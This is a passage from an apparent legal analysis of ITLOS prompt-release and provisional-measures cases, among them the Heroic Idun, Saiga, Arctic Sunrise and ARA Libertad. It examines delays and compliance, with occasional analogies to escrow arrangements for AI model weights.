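- A State must not use confiscation to upset the balance that the Convention strikes between flag States and coastal States.
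- It must not prevent the owner from going to the local courts, or the flag State from applying for prompt release.
- Its proceedings must meet international standards of due process.
- It must not confiscate a ship in "unjustified haste".

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attached great significance to the warning about haste, though the warning did not get the *Tomimaru* released. The Tribunal did not define unjustified haste or explain how it would respond to it. Presumably it would disregard the confiscation and order release, since the warning would otherwise have little point. Japan had not complained of unfair proceedings, so the judges did not have to decide either point. The Russian city court had confiscated the ship 58 days after its arrest, and the appeal court had confirmed the confiscation by day 85. The Tribunal did not criticise either court's speed.

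The Tribunal said that owners and flag States must act within a reasonable time. There is still no fixed deadline, but a flag State that waits now risks the national courts finishing first.

Japan lost mainly because it delayed, although Russian procedure had also made it hard for the owner to get a bond set. According to Cogliati-Bantz, the owner asked the coast guard for a bond on 30 November 2006. Russia was running a criminal case against the master and an administrative case against the owner, and one agency said it could not set a bond because it had passed its papers to the criminal investigators. The city court also refused to set one, and the owner's lawyers did not challenge the refusal. Judge Yanai objected to these parallel proceedings in a declaration and wrote that national procedures for release should be "simple and transparent". If Japan had applied to the Tribunal on the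 day the owner first asked for a bond, it could have expected a ruling around 30 December, two days after the city court confiscated the ship but while the appeal was still open.

### The *Juno Trader*'s disputed confiscation

The *Juno Trader* case of 2004 suggests that an open appeal might have been enough. The ship's owner had not paid a fine imposed by a fisheries commission in Guinea-Bissau. The government claimed that the ship had therefore become State property in early November, about two weeks before Saint Vincent and the Grenadines applied for its release. Guinea-Bissau argued that Saint Vincent was no longer the flag State and so could not bring the case.

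The commission was an administrative body, and Cogliati-Bantz recalls considerable confusion about the effect of its decision under Guinea-Bissau's law. Five days after the application, a court in Bissau suspended the decision. The Tribunal held that the ship had not definitively changed nationality and ordered its release. It did not settle how a final change of ownership would affect a ship's flag.

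The two judgments suggest that a confiscation defeats an application only once the detaining State's courts can no longer undo it. This test is clear enough for judges who have a month to rule, but the detaining State controls most of what it depends on, including how many appeals its law allows and how fast its courts hear them. A State with efficient courts and a short appeal period could lawfully complete a confiscation within a few weeks, and the flag State would have trouble calling that unjustified haste.

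### The *Heroic Idun* in Equatorial Guinea

A government can move a ship much faster than a court can confiscate it. ITLOS's *The M/T "Heroic Idun" (No. 2) Case (Marshall Islands/Equatorial Guinea)* (2026) describes how the tanker *Heroic Idun* arrived near a Nigerian offshore oil terminal on 7 August 2022 to load crude oil, without yet having the necessary permits. The next evening, a Nigerian navy ship with its tracking signal switched off approached the tanker. The tanker's master refused to follow the navy ship and headed further out to sea. The Marshall Islands later said the crew had feared pirates, but Equatorial Guinea replied that the terminal had told the crew it was a navy ship.

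On 10 August, Nigerian officials asked Equatorial Guinea, by WhatsApp and in a diplomatic note, to arrest the tanker. The note also asked it to hand over the ship and crew. Two days later, an Equatoguinean warship found the tanker drifting in the exclusive economic zone of a third country, São Tomé and Príncipe. The warship's crew said they had orders to shoot if there was any "suspect operation" and led the tanker to the port of Luba. The authorities took 15 of the 26 crew members ashore, leaving 11 on board, although the ship's safety certificate required at least 16.

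Equatorial Guinea finished its investigation by 23 August but kept the ship and let Nigerian officials question the crew. In September it fined the master for sailing through its zone without permission and without displaying a flag. The owners transferred €2,000,132 on 4 October, but the ship did not leave. By then Nigeria had formally asked for the ship again. Over the following weeks the two governments arranged the handover while the Marshall Islands tried diplomacy and then turned to the Tribunal.

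| Date in 2022 | Equatorial Guinea and Nigeria | The Marshall Islands and the Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Equatorial Guinea approves the transfer | – |
| 28 October | – | The Marshall Islands warns that it may go to court |
| 4 November | – | The Marshall Islands learns of the planned transfer |
| 5 November | The two governments sign the handover | – |
| 10 November | – | The Marshall Islands applies for prompt release; the Tribunal notifies Equatorial Guinea |
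| 11 November | The ship sails under naval escort | The President sets the hearing for 24 November |
| 12 November | The ship reaches Nigeria | – |
| 15 November | – | The President closes the case at the Marshall Islands' request |

The ship nearly left before any application was filed. The Republic of the Marshall Islands told the Tribunal that the crew had expected to sail on 6 November. The departure was delayed because the ship had technical problems, including with its anchor, and the chief engineer was in hospital with chest pains.

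In its application, the Marshall Islands warned that the transfer might take place that same day and asked the Tribunal's President to call on Equatorial Guinea to keep the ship where it was. It made a similar request on 11 November. According to ITLOS's *The M/T "Heroic Idun" Case (Marshall Islands v. Equatorial Guinea)* (2022), the Registrar replied that she had forwarded the letter to Equatorial Guinea and that the Tribunal would treat the application as urgent. The order does not mention any request from the President himself. Such a request might not have helped, since the ship sailed on 11 November under an agreement signed six days earlier. The Tribunal had met its deadlines, but the hearing was still 13 days away.

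An earlier application would have had a better chance. The Marshall Islands had been objecting to a possible transfer since 26 August. If it had applied then, the Tribunal's time limits would have required a ruling by about 27 September, a month before Equatorial Guinea approved the handover. The Marshall Islands had reason to wait, because the owners expected the ship's release after the investigation and again after paying the fine, but the delay gave Nigeria more time to negotiate.

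The Marshall Islands might have lost even if the ship had stayed. This was not a fisheries or pollution arrest, so the Marshall Islands relied on the wider reading of Article 292, which would include detentions that the Convention forbids. It also asked the judges to count the €2,000,132 fine as the security. In the later case on the merits, Equatorial Guinea argued that the prompt release rules had never applied. The Marshall Islands left its claim under those rules out of its final submissions, so whether they applied is still an open question.

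### What the Marshall Islands got in 2026

Nigeria held the ship for another six and a half months. On 27 April 2023 the owners agreed to plead guilty to a lesser offence, pay a fine and a further sum, and publish an apology in the shipping newspaper *Lloyd's List*. Nigeria dropped the charges against the crew and released everyone on 27 May. Gunn and Cyrson, who both worked on the case for the Marshall Islands, date the plea agreement to the day of the release in *International tribunal case clarifies anti-piracy endorsement powers*, but the judgment puts it a month earlier.

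The Marshall Islands had meanwhile started an arbitration against Equatorial Guinea. In April 2023 the two States moved it to a five-judge special chamber of the Tribunal, with one judge chosen by each side. The chamber heard the case in October 2025 and gave judgment on 27 May 2026, exactly three years after Nigeria released the ship.

The chamber held unanimously that Equatorial Guinea had violated freedom of navigation by seizing the tanker. Equatorial Guinea had no adequate grounds to suspect piracy, because Nigeria's messages did not describe an attack on another ship, and it had made no inquiries in the roughly 60 hours before the seizure. The chamber also found the fine unlawful. By four votes to one, it condemned Equatorial Guinea's treatment of the crew and its forced transfer of them to Nigeria without due process.

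It rejected the claim that Equatorial Guinea should have notified the Marshall Islands of the arrest, finding no general duty in the Convention to tell a flag State about enforcement against its ships. Article 73 does require notice of fisheries arrests, but in other cases a flag State may have to rely on the owner to learn that it needs to act.

ITLOS's *Special Chamber Delivers Its Judgment* (2026) lists the compensation, which the table groups by type of loss.

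| Loss | Compensation before interest |
|---|---|
| Lost charter income | US$5,900,000.00 |
| Harm to the crew, at US$1,750 per person per day | US$4,186,000.00 |
| Fuel | US$939,334.56 |
| Extra pay, medical care and local assistance for the crew | US$542,270.46 |
| Dry-docking and repairs | US$300,000.00 |
| Port and agency fees, higher insurance premiums | US$129,295.88 |
| Repatriation, replacement crew and other travel | US$105,683.21 |
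| **Total in dollars** | **US$12,102,584.11** |
| Refund of the fine | €2,000,132.00 |

Press reports give different totals for the award. *Marshall Islands welcomes landmark ruling on unlawful vessel interception and detention*, in Ship Management International, puts it at more than US$14 million, which is correct if the fine is converted into dollars. *Landmark Defense of Freedom of Navigation* (Gunn and Cyrson, 2026) gives "over €14 million", which appears to be the dollar figure in the wrong currency. Either way, it is the largest sum the Tribunal has awarded. Interest at 4.5% a year on the fine and part of the crew's costs adds about €350,000 to the refund.

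The award covers only the harm that Equatorial Guinea caused during the 92 days it held the ship, including repairs and other costs that came to light later. The Marshall Islands received nothing for the 197 days in Nigeria. The chamber accepted that a forced transfer under naval escort was not a release, and that the effects of the unlawful seizure continued afterwards. But it found that the Marshall Islands had not proved a sufficiently direct link between Equatorial Guinea's conduct and the losses in Nigeria, which was not a party to the case. The chamber declared the transfer itself unlawful, which supports Gunn and Cyrson's conclusion that a State cannot shed responsibility by passing a ship to another State. However, Equatorial Guinea did not have to compensate for losses that arose after the handover, and this could encourage a government to transfer a ship to limit what it owes.

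The chamber also considered whether Equatorial Guinea had wrongly aggravated the dispute by sending the ship away after the prompt release application. Equatorial Guinea objected that one side should not be able to "file proceedings and demand a standstill". The judges confirmed that States with a case pending before an international court must not make the dispute worse, but they found no violation because they regarded the application as a separate dispute from the one before them. They did not decide whether Equatorial Guinea had failed to cooperate in that earlier case, which was closed.

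This answer is unsatisfying because no court has decided whether a detaining State may send a ship away while a prompt release application is pending. The Marshall Islands withdrew the first case because the ship was gone, so the judges who could have ruled on the transfer never did. The judges in the second case treated it as a question for others to decide.

### Outrunning a fast court

A government that already holds a ship can send it away with a single order. Even a ruling within a week would have come too late for the *Heroic Idun*, so a shorter Tribunal timetable would not have solved this problem. The flag State needs a rule that automatically bars the government from moving or confiscating the ship as soon as the flag State applies for its release. Without one, the flag State may be left with a claim for money, and the judgment on the Marshall Islands' claim came three and a half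 years after its application.

A neutral custodian would make it harder to move model weights before a ruling, because the supplier could not move the escrowed copy itself. The supplier's government still might, for example by ordering a custodian on its territory to return or delete the files. The supplier could also copy Russia's argument by getting a court at home to cancel the user State's rights before the release case ended. An escrow agreement could guard against both by keeping the custodian outside the supplier's country and forbidding it to return, delete or transfer the weights once a user State gives notice of a dispute. A court ruling obtained after that notice should not count against release. Late compensation would be worth less to a user State than it was to the *Heroic Idun*'s owners, because the model would be outdated by then, while the owners at least got back a tanker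 they could charter out again.

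## Whether the judgments were carried out

In six cases, the Tribunal has ordered a detaining State to free a ship. The *Saiga* (after a long delay), the *Camouco* and the *Hoshinmaru* certainly left port. There is no readily available record that the other three, the *Monte Confurco*, the *Volga* and the *Juno Trader*, were released, or that a State refused to release any of them once the owner had paid.

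### What the judgment requires

A prompt release judgment binds both States from the day the Tribunal reads it out, but the detaining State does not have to release the ship until somebody posts the security, as ITLOS explains in its guide to proceedings. It must then comply promptly, though neither the Convention nor the Rules say how many days it has. If nobody posts the security, the ship can stay in port indefinitely without anyone breaching the judgment.

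The Tribunal has no police or ships, and the detained vessel is usually in a harbour that the losing State controls. A State that wins at the International Court of Justice can ask the United Nations Security Council to act on the judgment. The Convention provides no equivalent for the Tribunal's judgments.

The Tribunal does not routinely check whether its prompt-release judgments were carried out. When it orders provisional measures, each side must report on its compliance, but the guide mentions no such report for prompt release. ITLOS's *The "Hoshinmaru" Case (Japan v. Russian Federation)* (2007) welcomes the ship's release based on an announcement by Japan's foreign ministry. A flag State that has paid and still doesn't have its ship can complain publicly or start another case, as Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had to do for the *Saiga*.

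### The *Saiga*'s extra 80 days

The judgment of 4 December 1997 let Saint Vincent provide the money part of the security as a letter of credit or bank guarantee, but did not prescribe the wording. Guinea's agent received a guarantee from the Swiss bank Crédit Suisse on 10 December, and the bank sent a clarification the next day. Guinea kept the ship and later told the Tribunal that the guarantee was not "reasonable". The Tribunal had set the amount, so the objection was presumably to the terms. The Tribunal's order of March 1998 quotes the objection but not the reasons for it, so it is hard to tell whether the objection was justified.

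Guinea meanwhile continued the prosecution, as Article 292 allowed. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines' *Request for the Prescription of Provisional Measures* (1998) gives the applicant's account. The public prosecutor charged the ship's master on the day the guarantee arrived, and the trial opened two days later, before the master could meet his lawyer. On 17 December the court fined him about US$15 million and ordered the ship's confiscation. (The Tribunal's later judgment mentions that the ship was seized and its cargo confiscated.) The summons also named Saint Vincent as liable, so Saint Vincent feared that Guinea would seize other ships under its flag to collect the fine. Guinea replied that naming the State had no legal effect.

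On 13 January 1998, three weeks after starting its arbitration against Guinea, Saint Vincent asked the Tribunal for provisional measures, including the release that the Tribunal had already ordered. An appeal court in Conakry ruled in the criminal case on 3 February. On 20 February, after the Tribunal's President helped the two governments talk, they agreed to bring the whole dispute to the Tribunal. The judges heard the request for provisional measures on 23 and 24 February. On 28 February, Guinea freed the ship, its master and the six crew members still in Conakry. The *Saiga* was in Dakar by 4 March.

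This sequence suggests that the second case influenced Guinea more than the first judgment did, although Guinea stated in the deed of release that it was carrying out the judgment of 4 December. Guinea also let the ship go even though its own courts had ruled against the master. On 11 March the Tribunal unanimously barred Guinea from taking or enforcing any further measures against the ship, its crew or its owners over the incident. This protected them from the fine until the Tribunal decided the merits.

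In the case on the merits, Saint Vincent asked the Tribunal to declare that Guinea had disobeyed the 1997 judgment. The Tribunal held in 1999 that a release 80 days after the bond was posted "cannot be considered as a prompt release". But it found no breach, by 17 votes to 3, because several factors had contributed to the delay and not all of them were Guinea's fault. The judgment does not list these factors, but Judge Laing mentioned disagreement over how to carry out the judgment, trouble with translation and communication, travel by the parties' representatives, and the novelty of the procedure.

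Those problems could explain a delay of two or three weeks, but 80 days is much harder to excuse. The phrase "not all" also implies that Guinea was to blame for some of the delay, but the Tribunal did not explain why that part was not a breach. It may have been reluctant to condemn a State that had eventually obeyed and then agreed to a full trial.

Guinea eventually paid for the delay. Saint Vincent had put the *Saiga*'s hire rate at US$4,250 a day, and the 1999 award for lost charter income equals exactly 153 days at that rate. Guinea had held the ship for 123 days, so the award covered the weeks after the guarantee arrived. The Tribunal also ordered Guinea to return the guarantee. It awarded the compensation because the arrest itself had been unlawful. If the arrest had been lawful, the owner would presumably have received nothing for the same delay.

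In the *Camouco* judgment of February 2000, the Tribunal specified what the bank guarantee had to contain, probably because of this dispute. The parties to an escrow agreement for model weights could attach the full text of the guarantee and name the banks they accept. The supplier would then have few grounds to object when the guarantee arrived.

### The record for all six ships

| Ship | Security posted | Ship released | What happened later |
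|---|---|---|---|
| *Saiga* | 10 December 1997 | 28 February 1998 | Reached Dakar; Tribunal ordered the return of the guarantee in 1999 |
| *Camouco* | Yes, date not found | By June 2000 | Returned to the toothfish trade; arrested again in 2003 |
| *Monte Confurco* | No record found | No record found | No record found |
| *Volga* | No record found | No record found | Australian courts held that the ship was forfeited |
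| *Juno Trader* | No record found | No record found | No record found |
| *Hoshinmaru* | 15 August 2007 | 16 August 2007 | Sailed for Japan |

The *Hoshinmaru* is the clearest success. The owner sent the money to a bank account that Russia had chosen, so there was no wording to dispute. *Japan Filed Applications at the International Tribunal* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2007) reports that the ship left Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky at 18.40 on the day the payment arrived. This was ten days after the judgment, and the owner had taken nine of those days to pay. With the *Saiga*, the owner's side took only six days and the detaining State took 80.

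France complied with the judgment on the *Camouco*, though the ship's release is less well documented. The owner must have posted the guarantee, since the Tribunal later remarked that it had caused no difficulty. The ship unloaded 200 tonnes of toothfish in Mauritius in June 2000, four months after the judgment. It then became the *Arvisa I*, under the flag of Uruguay. When an Australian research vessel met it in Antarctic waters in January 2002, it had no visible identification, and its crew claimed it was a Mauritian ship called the *Kambott*. The French navy arrested it again off the Kerguelen Islands in July 2003, when it was named the *Eternal* and registered in the Netherlands Antilles.

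The *Volga*'s owner, a Russian company called Olbers, had sued in Australia in May 2002, before Russia went to the Tribunal. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed the claim in *Olbers v Commonwealth of Australia (No 4)* (2004), holding that the ship had automatically become Australian government property because of the fishing offences. According to *The Volga cases*, a case study of both proceedings, a higher court rejected the owner's appeal and the High Court refused to hear a further one. The owner was still suing over the ship more than a year after the Tribunal's order, which might mean that it never posted the bond, but it might also have posted the bond, recovered the ship and kept contesting its ownership.

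An owner who expected to lose in court would have had a sensible commercial reason not to pay. The bond equalled the ship's full value, so paying it would in effect have meant buying the *Volga* a second time. Gullett (2004) predicted in *Developments in Australian fisheries law* that owners would probably abandon their ships and crews when the bond greatly exceeded the ship's value. By his reasoning, an owner pays only if the bond costs less than buying, equipping and crewing a replacement and losing the fishing time.

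Gullett was writing about a law Australia passed in March 2004, fifteen months after the *Volga* ruling. It allowed the fisheries authority to add the cost of chasing a ship to the bond, which the fisheries minister thought could come to AU$4–5 million. It also raised the maximum fine for foreign vessels over 24 metres from AU$550,000 to AU$825,000. Gullett doubted that the Tribunal would accept bonds of this kind as reasonable. A State can therefore obey a ruling and still change its laws to make release more expensive for the next owner.

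None of the three flag States whose ships are unaccounted for brought a second case over a failure to release. Saint Vincent, the flag State of the *Juno Trader*, knew it could do so because it had brought such a case over the *Saiga* within two weeks of the guarantee's arrival. The lack of second cases is some evidence, though weak, that no detaining State kept a ship after receiving the security. A government may drop a matter for diplomatic reasons or because an owner has stopped paying the lawyers.

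### Why a State might obey

Complying is usually easy for the detaining State. In four of the six cases, it had already named a sum for the ship's release before the Tribunal ruled, and the judges changed only the amount and the conditions. International Law Observer's *Update on the Hoshinmaru case* treats Russia's conduct as a good sign for international law but concedes that complying was probably not too difficult. *Twenty Years of Prompt Release of Vessels* adds that these cases do not necessarily stem from a dispute, so a government can lose one without giving up a position it cares about. Guinea did have a position to defend, since it denied that it had any duty to release the *Saiga*, and it took far longer to release the ship than the only other State whose release date is known.

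The security also makes it easier for the detaining state to comply, if it is large enough. Russia got 10 million roubles to hold in place of the *Hoshinmaru*. Guinea had a guarantee and fuel together worth about US$1.3 million, but the fine was about US$15 million, so keeping the ship may have seemed a better way to collect it.

It is harder to tell how much reputation mattered. The Tribunal publicly noted the "prompt compliance" of both sides the day after the *Hoshinmaru* sailed, and a government may value such recognition. But Russia did not comply promptly with the Tribunal's later provisional measures, which required it to free the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* and three Ukrainian naval vessels. Russia had the same reputation to protect in those cases, but much more at stake politically. A government that had cut off access to an AI model for national security reasons would probably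 behave more like Russia in the later cases than like Russia in 2007.

States that expect to deal with each other again have a further reason to comply. Japanese boats fish in Russian waters under licence, as the *Hoshinmaru* did, and both countries benefit from the arrangement. France answered three prompt release applications in fifteen months, before largely the same judges, and would have struggled to defend its bonds in the second case if it had ignored the ruling in the first. An AI supplier that wanted to keep selling to a user State would have a similar motive, although a supplier that has cut off a customer may already have accepted losing its business.

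All these explanations rest on very few cases. If detaining States obeyed only half the time, there would still be a one in eight chance of three releases out of three. The cases are also not a random sample. A flag State chooses whether to sue, and an owner who expects a government to ignore the Tribunal may prefer to pay whatever that government demands, so the worst detentions may never have led to an application. Six of the ten applications were against France, Russia or Australia, which all had working courts and large maritime interests.

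This selection is incomplete, because some flag States have sued States that seemed unlikely to obey. Saint Vincent applied against Guinea when the procedure was new and nobody could know whether a State would obey. The Marshall Islands applied against Equatorial Guinea despite having no faith in that country's courts, and Equatorial Guinea sent the *Heroic Idun* away the next day.

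## Provisional measures as the other fast route

The Tribunal ordered Russia to free the *Arctic Sunrise* and the three Ukrainian naval vessels under Article 290 of the Convention, on provisional measures. Since 2007, flag States that wanted a ship back quickly have mostly relied on this article. Article 290(5) is the closest alternative to prompt release because it also gives the Tribunal compulsory jurisdiction.

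### How Article 290(5) works

When two States have not chosen the same court for their disputes, the Convention sends them to arbitration. Until the arbitrators are in place, the Tribunal can protect both sides' rights, as ITLOS's *Tribunal orders release of Argentine frigate “ARA Libertad* (2012) explains. ITLOS describes the steps in its guide to proceedings:

1. The applicant starts the arbitration by sending the other State a written notice of its claim.
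2. It also sends a request for provisional measures, which can be part of the same notice.
3. The two States have two weeks to agree on a court for the request. If they do not, the applicant can take it to the Tribunal.
4. The Tribunal generally holds a hearing two to three weeks later and gives its order about a month after the filing.
5. Both States must comply promptly and report to the Tribunal on what they have done.

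The arbitrators can later confirm, change or cancel the measures. A State whose dispute is already before the Tribunal can request the same kind of order at any time under Article 290(1).

The Tribunal first asks whether the future arbitrators would have jurisdiction *prima facie* (at first sight), and also whether the matter is urgent. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber delivers its Order in Case concerning an inquiry* (2026), the rights claimed must be at least plausible, and urgency means a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable harm to them.

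| | Prompt release (Article 292) | Provisional measures (Article 290(5)) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Flag State only | Either party to the dispute |
| Earliest filing | Ten days after the detention | Two weeks after notice of the request, with arbitration begun |
| Jurisdiction | The Tribunal decides it finally | The arbitrators need only appear to have it |
| Claim | A plausible breach of a duty to release against security | A plausible right under the Convention |
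| Urgency | No need to show it | Risk of irreparable harm before the arbitrators can act |
| Security | Required | At the judges' discretion |
| Effect | Final on release | Until the arbitrators decide otherwise |
| Deadline for the ruling | About a month, under the Rules | None, but about a month in practice |

Neither route requires much proof that the applicant is right. They differ more on urgency. Article 292, unlike provisional measures, does not require the applicant to show that further delay would do lasting damage, so Panama could wait 111 days to apply for the *Camouco*'s release and still win.

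### The *ARA Libertad*, 2012

The *ARA Libertad*, a tall ship that Argentina's navy uses for training, arrived in the Ghanaian port of Tema on 1 October 2012 for a four-day visit, with Ghana's permission. A court in Accra then stopped it from leaving. Reuters' *ARA Libertad Sets Sail* (2012) reports that the hedge fund NML Capital had asked for the order, claiming US$300 million from Argentina's 2002 debt default.

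Prompt release would have been a poor fit because the detention had nothing to do with fishing or pollution, and Argentina refused to post a bond. Ghana pointed out that Argentina could free the ship at once by paying security to the Ghanaian courts. Argentina replied that any condition, financial or otherwise, would deny the immunity that warships have from foreign courts, according to ITLOS's *The “ARA Libertad” Case (Argentina v. Ghana)* (2012).

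Argentina first had to withdraw an exclusion it had declared in 1995, which kept disputes over military activities out of binding settlement. It did so on 26 October 2012 and sent Ghana its notice of arbitration four days later. On 7 November, port officials tried to board the ship and move it by force. Argentina applied to the Tribunal on 14 November, as soon as the two weeks were over.

The order's legal basis was weak. Under Article 32, nothing in the Convention affects the immunities of warships, which suggests that the immunity comes from elsewhere. Ghana argued that a warship's immunity in port came from other rules of international law, which arbitrators under the Convention could not apply. The Tribunal answered that a dispute about the Convention appeared to exist because the two States disagreed about whether Article 32 applied in ports. That test is easy to meet, since an applicant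 can nearly always produce a disagreement about whether an article applies. A legal comment reposted in DIPublico's *ITLOS order Ghana to release Argentine navy ship* called the unanimous order unexpected.

Ghana also argued that there was no urgency because the arbitrators would soon be in place. The judges thought the events of 7 November might happen again. On 15 December they ordered Ghana to release the ship "forthwith and unconditionally", and it sailed four days later. Ghana's government probably lost little by obeying, because the money at stake belonged to a hedge fund.

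Although the order was formally provisional, the arbitrators had no practical way to return the ship to Tema once it had gone home, and Argentina had left no security behind. Model weights would be just as hard to take back once released.

### The *Arctic Sunrise*, 2013

Russian agents seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, in September 2013 after a protest at an oil platform. They arrested all 30 people on board. The Netherlands began an arbitration on 4 October and applied to the Tribunal on 21 October.

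Russia refused to take part, citing its declaration excluding disputes over law enforcement in its zone. The Tribunal held that such declarations can exclude only disputes over fisheries and marine research. On 22 November, the Tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone detained once the Netherlands had posted a bond of €3.6 million, according to ITLOS's *Tribunal orders the release of the Arctic Sunrise and the detained persons* (2013). The order in effect gave a protest ship the same release on bond that Article 292 provides for fishing boats.

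The Netherlands posted the bond on 2 December. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the arbitration, the 30 had already been released on bail by 29 November, and an amnesty followed on 18 December. The foreigners among them could leave Russia by 29 December. Russia did not lift the ship's arrest until 6 June 2014, 186 days after the bond was posted. Because the 30 went free through bail and an amnesty, Russia never had to concede that it was obeying the Tribunal.

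In August 2015 the arbitrators held unanimously that the seizure was unlawful. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, they also found that Russia had breached the Convention by failing to comply with the Tribunal's order. This was a firmer response than Guinea had faced over the *Saiga*, when the Tribunal said that 80 days was too slow but found no breach. The Netherlands was also entitled to recover the cost of the bank guarantee, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Sterling put the damages at more than €5 million in *Russia told to pay Dutch 6 million over Greenpeace Arctic Sunrise seizure*. The two governments settled for €2.7 million in 2019.

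### The Ukrainian naval vessels and the military exception

On 25 November 2018, two Ukrainian warships and a naval tug tried to sail from the Black Sea through the Kerch Strait. Russian coast guard ships blocked them. When the Ukrainians turned back, the Russians chased them, opened fire and captured the three vessels and the 24 servicemen aboard.

Like Argentina in 1995, both Russia and Ukraine had used Article 298 to exclude disputes over military activities. The capture of warships by gunfire looks like an obvious example. If the dispute was excluded, arbitrators would have had no jurisdiction over it, and the Tribunal would have had no case to protect with interim measures. Russia did not attend the hearing but argued in a memorandum of 7 May 2019 that the dispute was excluded.

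The Tribunal held that whether an activity is military depends on what actually happened, not on the type of ship or the parties' labels. The dispute began over Russia's rules for passing through the strait, and warships use straits in peacetime without conducting a military operation. Russia had used force to arrest ships that were already leaving, and had then prosecuted the sailors for crossing its border illegally. The judges thought this looked more like law enforcement. On 25 May 2019 they ordered Russia, by 19 votes to 1, to release the vessels and their crews immediately, without requiring security.

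Neither government was consistent. Russia called the men's capture a military matter in Hamburg but was treating them as border offenders, while Ukraine called them prisoners of war. As in the *Saiga* case, a party's choice of label depended on which court it was addressing.

The decision still narrowed the exception considerably. Ishii's *Case Concerning the Detention of Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (2019) cites a comment by the law professor James Kraska that asked whether the Tribunal had killed it. In 2016, arbitrators between the Philippines and China had declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal because it was a military situation. In June 2022, the arbitrators in the Ukrainian case partly sided with Russia. They held that the events of 25 November 2018 were military activities up to a point they would determine later, but that events after the arrest were not. The continuing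 detention, and therefore most of the basis for the Tribunal's order, stayed within their jurisdiction.

The 24 sailors went home on 7 September 2019 in a prisoner exchange, 105 days after the order. Russia returned the ships that November. The exchange hardly counts as compliance, because Ukraine had to give up prisoners to get back people Russia already had a duty to release. The arbitration is still open, and ITLOS's *Calendar of Events* shows that the Tribunal's President appointed a new arbitrator on 24 July 2026.

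An escrow agreement that excuses a cutoff on national security grounds should therefore specify who decides whether the excuse applies, and on what evidence.

### Refusals and narrower orders up to late 2026

Requests under Article 290 have not always freed the ship. Mexico detained the *Zheng He*, a dredger from Luxembourg, in Tampico on 1 November 2023 after a customs inspection, and claimed about US$96 million in customs duties. Luxembourg brought an ordinary case to the Tribunal in June 2024 and asked for provisional measures under Article 290(1). The judges refused the following month because they saw no urgent risk to the ship or its 36 crew members, according to Courthouse News' *Maritime tribunal refuses to issue emergency measures over detained ship*.

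Diplomacy eventually freed the ship. The two governments reached an understanding on 28 October 2025 and, according to Withers, the law firm that represented Mexico, the dredger left Tampico on 13 March 2026. It had been detained for more than 28 months. ITLOS's *Case removed from Tribunal's List* (2026) gives 16 March as the formal end of the case. The loss from keeping an expensive ship idle does not count as irreparable harm if money can compensate for it later, but prompt release exists to prevent that loss.

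The seabed mining orders of 18 July 2026 applied the procedure to a dispute that didn't involve a ship. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining beyond national waters, was investigating whether two companies, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, had broken their exploration contracts. The companies sued on 5 June and asked the Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber to suspend the inquiry. The chamber let it continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions to the companies, and required compliance reports by 31 August. Companies can sue in their own names in this chamber, so neither had to depend on a government the way a shipowner does.

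Before the hearing, the chamber's President had also called on the parties not to undermine a future order, as the rules allow. The Authority evidently took this direction seriously, because it asked the chamber to withdraw it by 9 a.m. Jamaican time on 6 July. The Tribunal's President had similarly called on Argentina and Ghana six days after Argentina applied. Such a call is weaker than an order, but the Marshall Islands never obtained even a call for the *Heroic Idun*.

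The latest order, of 28 November 2026, concerned the Sea Lion oil project near the Falkland Islands. Argentina notified Britain of its claim on 28 September and asked the Tribunal on 13 October to halt the project. ITLOS's *Case concerning hydrocarbon exploitation in the South-West Atlantic Ocean* (2026) records a hearing on 10 and 11 November. Britain had said beforehand that any measures would be binding, according to MercoPress' *London says it will abide by any law of the sea provisional* (2026).

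The judges did not reach the question of urgency because they found, by 18 votes to 3, that arbitrators would not have jurisdiction even at first sight. Argentina's main claims depended on who owns the islands, which the Convention does not govern. Argentina still came away with British assurances, recorded in the order, that drilling would not start before 21 March 2027 and extraction not before March 2028 (MercoPress, *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion*, 2026). According to the Lowy Institute's *Sea Lion*, the arbitral tribunal should be in place within about two months, so the arbitrators may be able to consider the matter before anyone drills.

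### Why prompt release applications dried up

*Twenty Years of Prompt Release of Vessels* noted the move towards provisional measures in 2017. These measures did not quite replace prompt release, because they were mostly used for ships that had no other fast remedy. The *ARA Libertad* was detained over a debt, the *Arctic Sunrise* over a protest, the Ukrainian vessels after a clash at a strait and the *Zheng He* over a customs matter. None was a fisheries or pollution arrest, so none could have succeeded as a prompt release case under the narrow reading of Article 292.

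The fishing cases must have stopped for other reasons. Four of the ten prompt release applications came from toothfish poaching in the far south, all between January 2000 and December 2002. Much of the demand would have disappeared when that trade shrank or its owners stopped fighting for their ships. Owners had reason to stop, because bonds could equal or exceed the value of an old longliner and the *Tomimaru* judgment showed that a national court could end the matter before the Tribunal ruled.

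Flag States may also have lost interest. Since 2010 the European Union has been able to ban fish imports from countries that fail to control their fleets, which makes it more awkward for a flag State to defend an alleged poacher before the Tribunal. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Applications have probably declined more because one group of litigants shrank than because of any defect in the procedure, though the *Heroic Idun* case will not have encouraged States to use it again.

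### Speed and obedience

The Tribunal has become slower to rule on provisional measures. It took 31 days to rule in the *ARA Libertad* case, 32 in the *Arctic Sunrise* case and 39 in the case of the Ukrainian vessels. In 2026 the seabed orders took 43 days and the Falklands order took 46, both well past the limit for a prompt release judgment.

An applicant under Article 290(5) must also give the other side two weeks' warning. This does little harm when the detaining State wants to keep the ship in port. It would have hurt the applicant in the case of the *Heroic Idun*, which Equatorial Guinea sent away within a day of the application.

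The Tribunal has ordered the release of ships under Article 290(5) in four cases. The fourth concerned the *San Padre Pio*, a Swiss tanker that Nigeria had arrested over a fuel transfer at sea.

| Ship | Order | Security | When the ship was free |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARA Libertad* | 15 December 2012 | None | 4 days after the order |
| *Arctic Sunrise* | 22 November 2013 | €3.6 million | 196 days after the order |
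| Ukrainian naval vessels | 25 May 2019 | None | Nearly six months after the order |
| *San Padre Pio* | 6 July 2019 | US$14 million | December 2021 |

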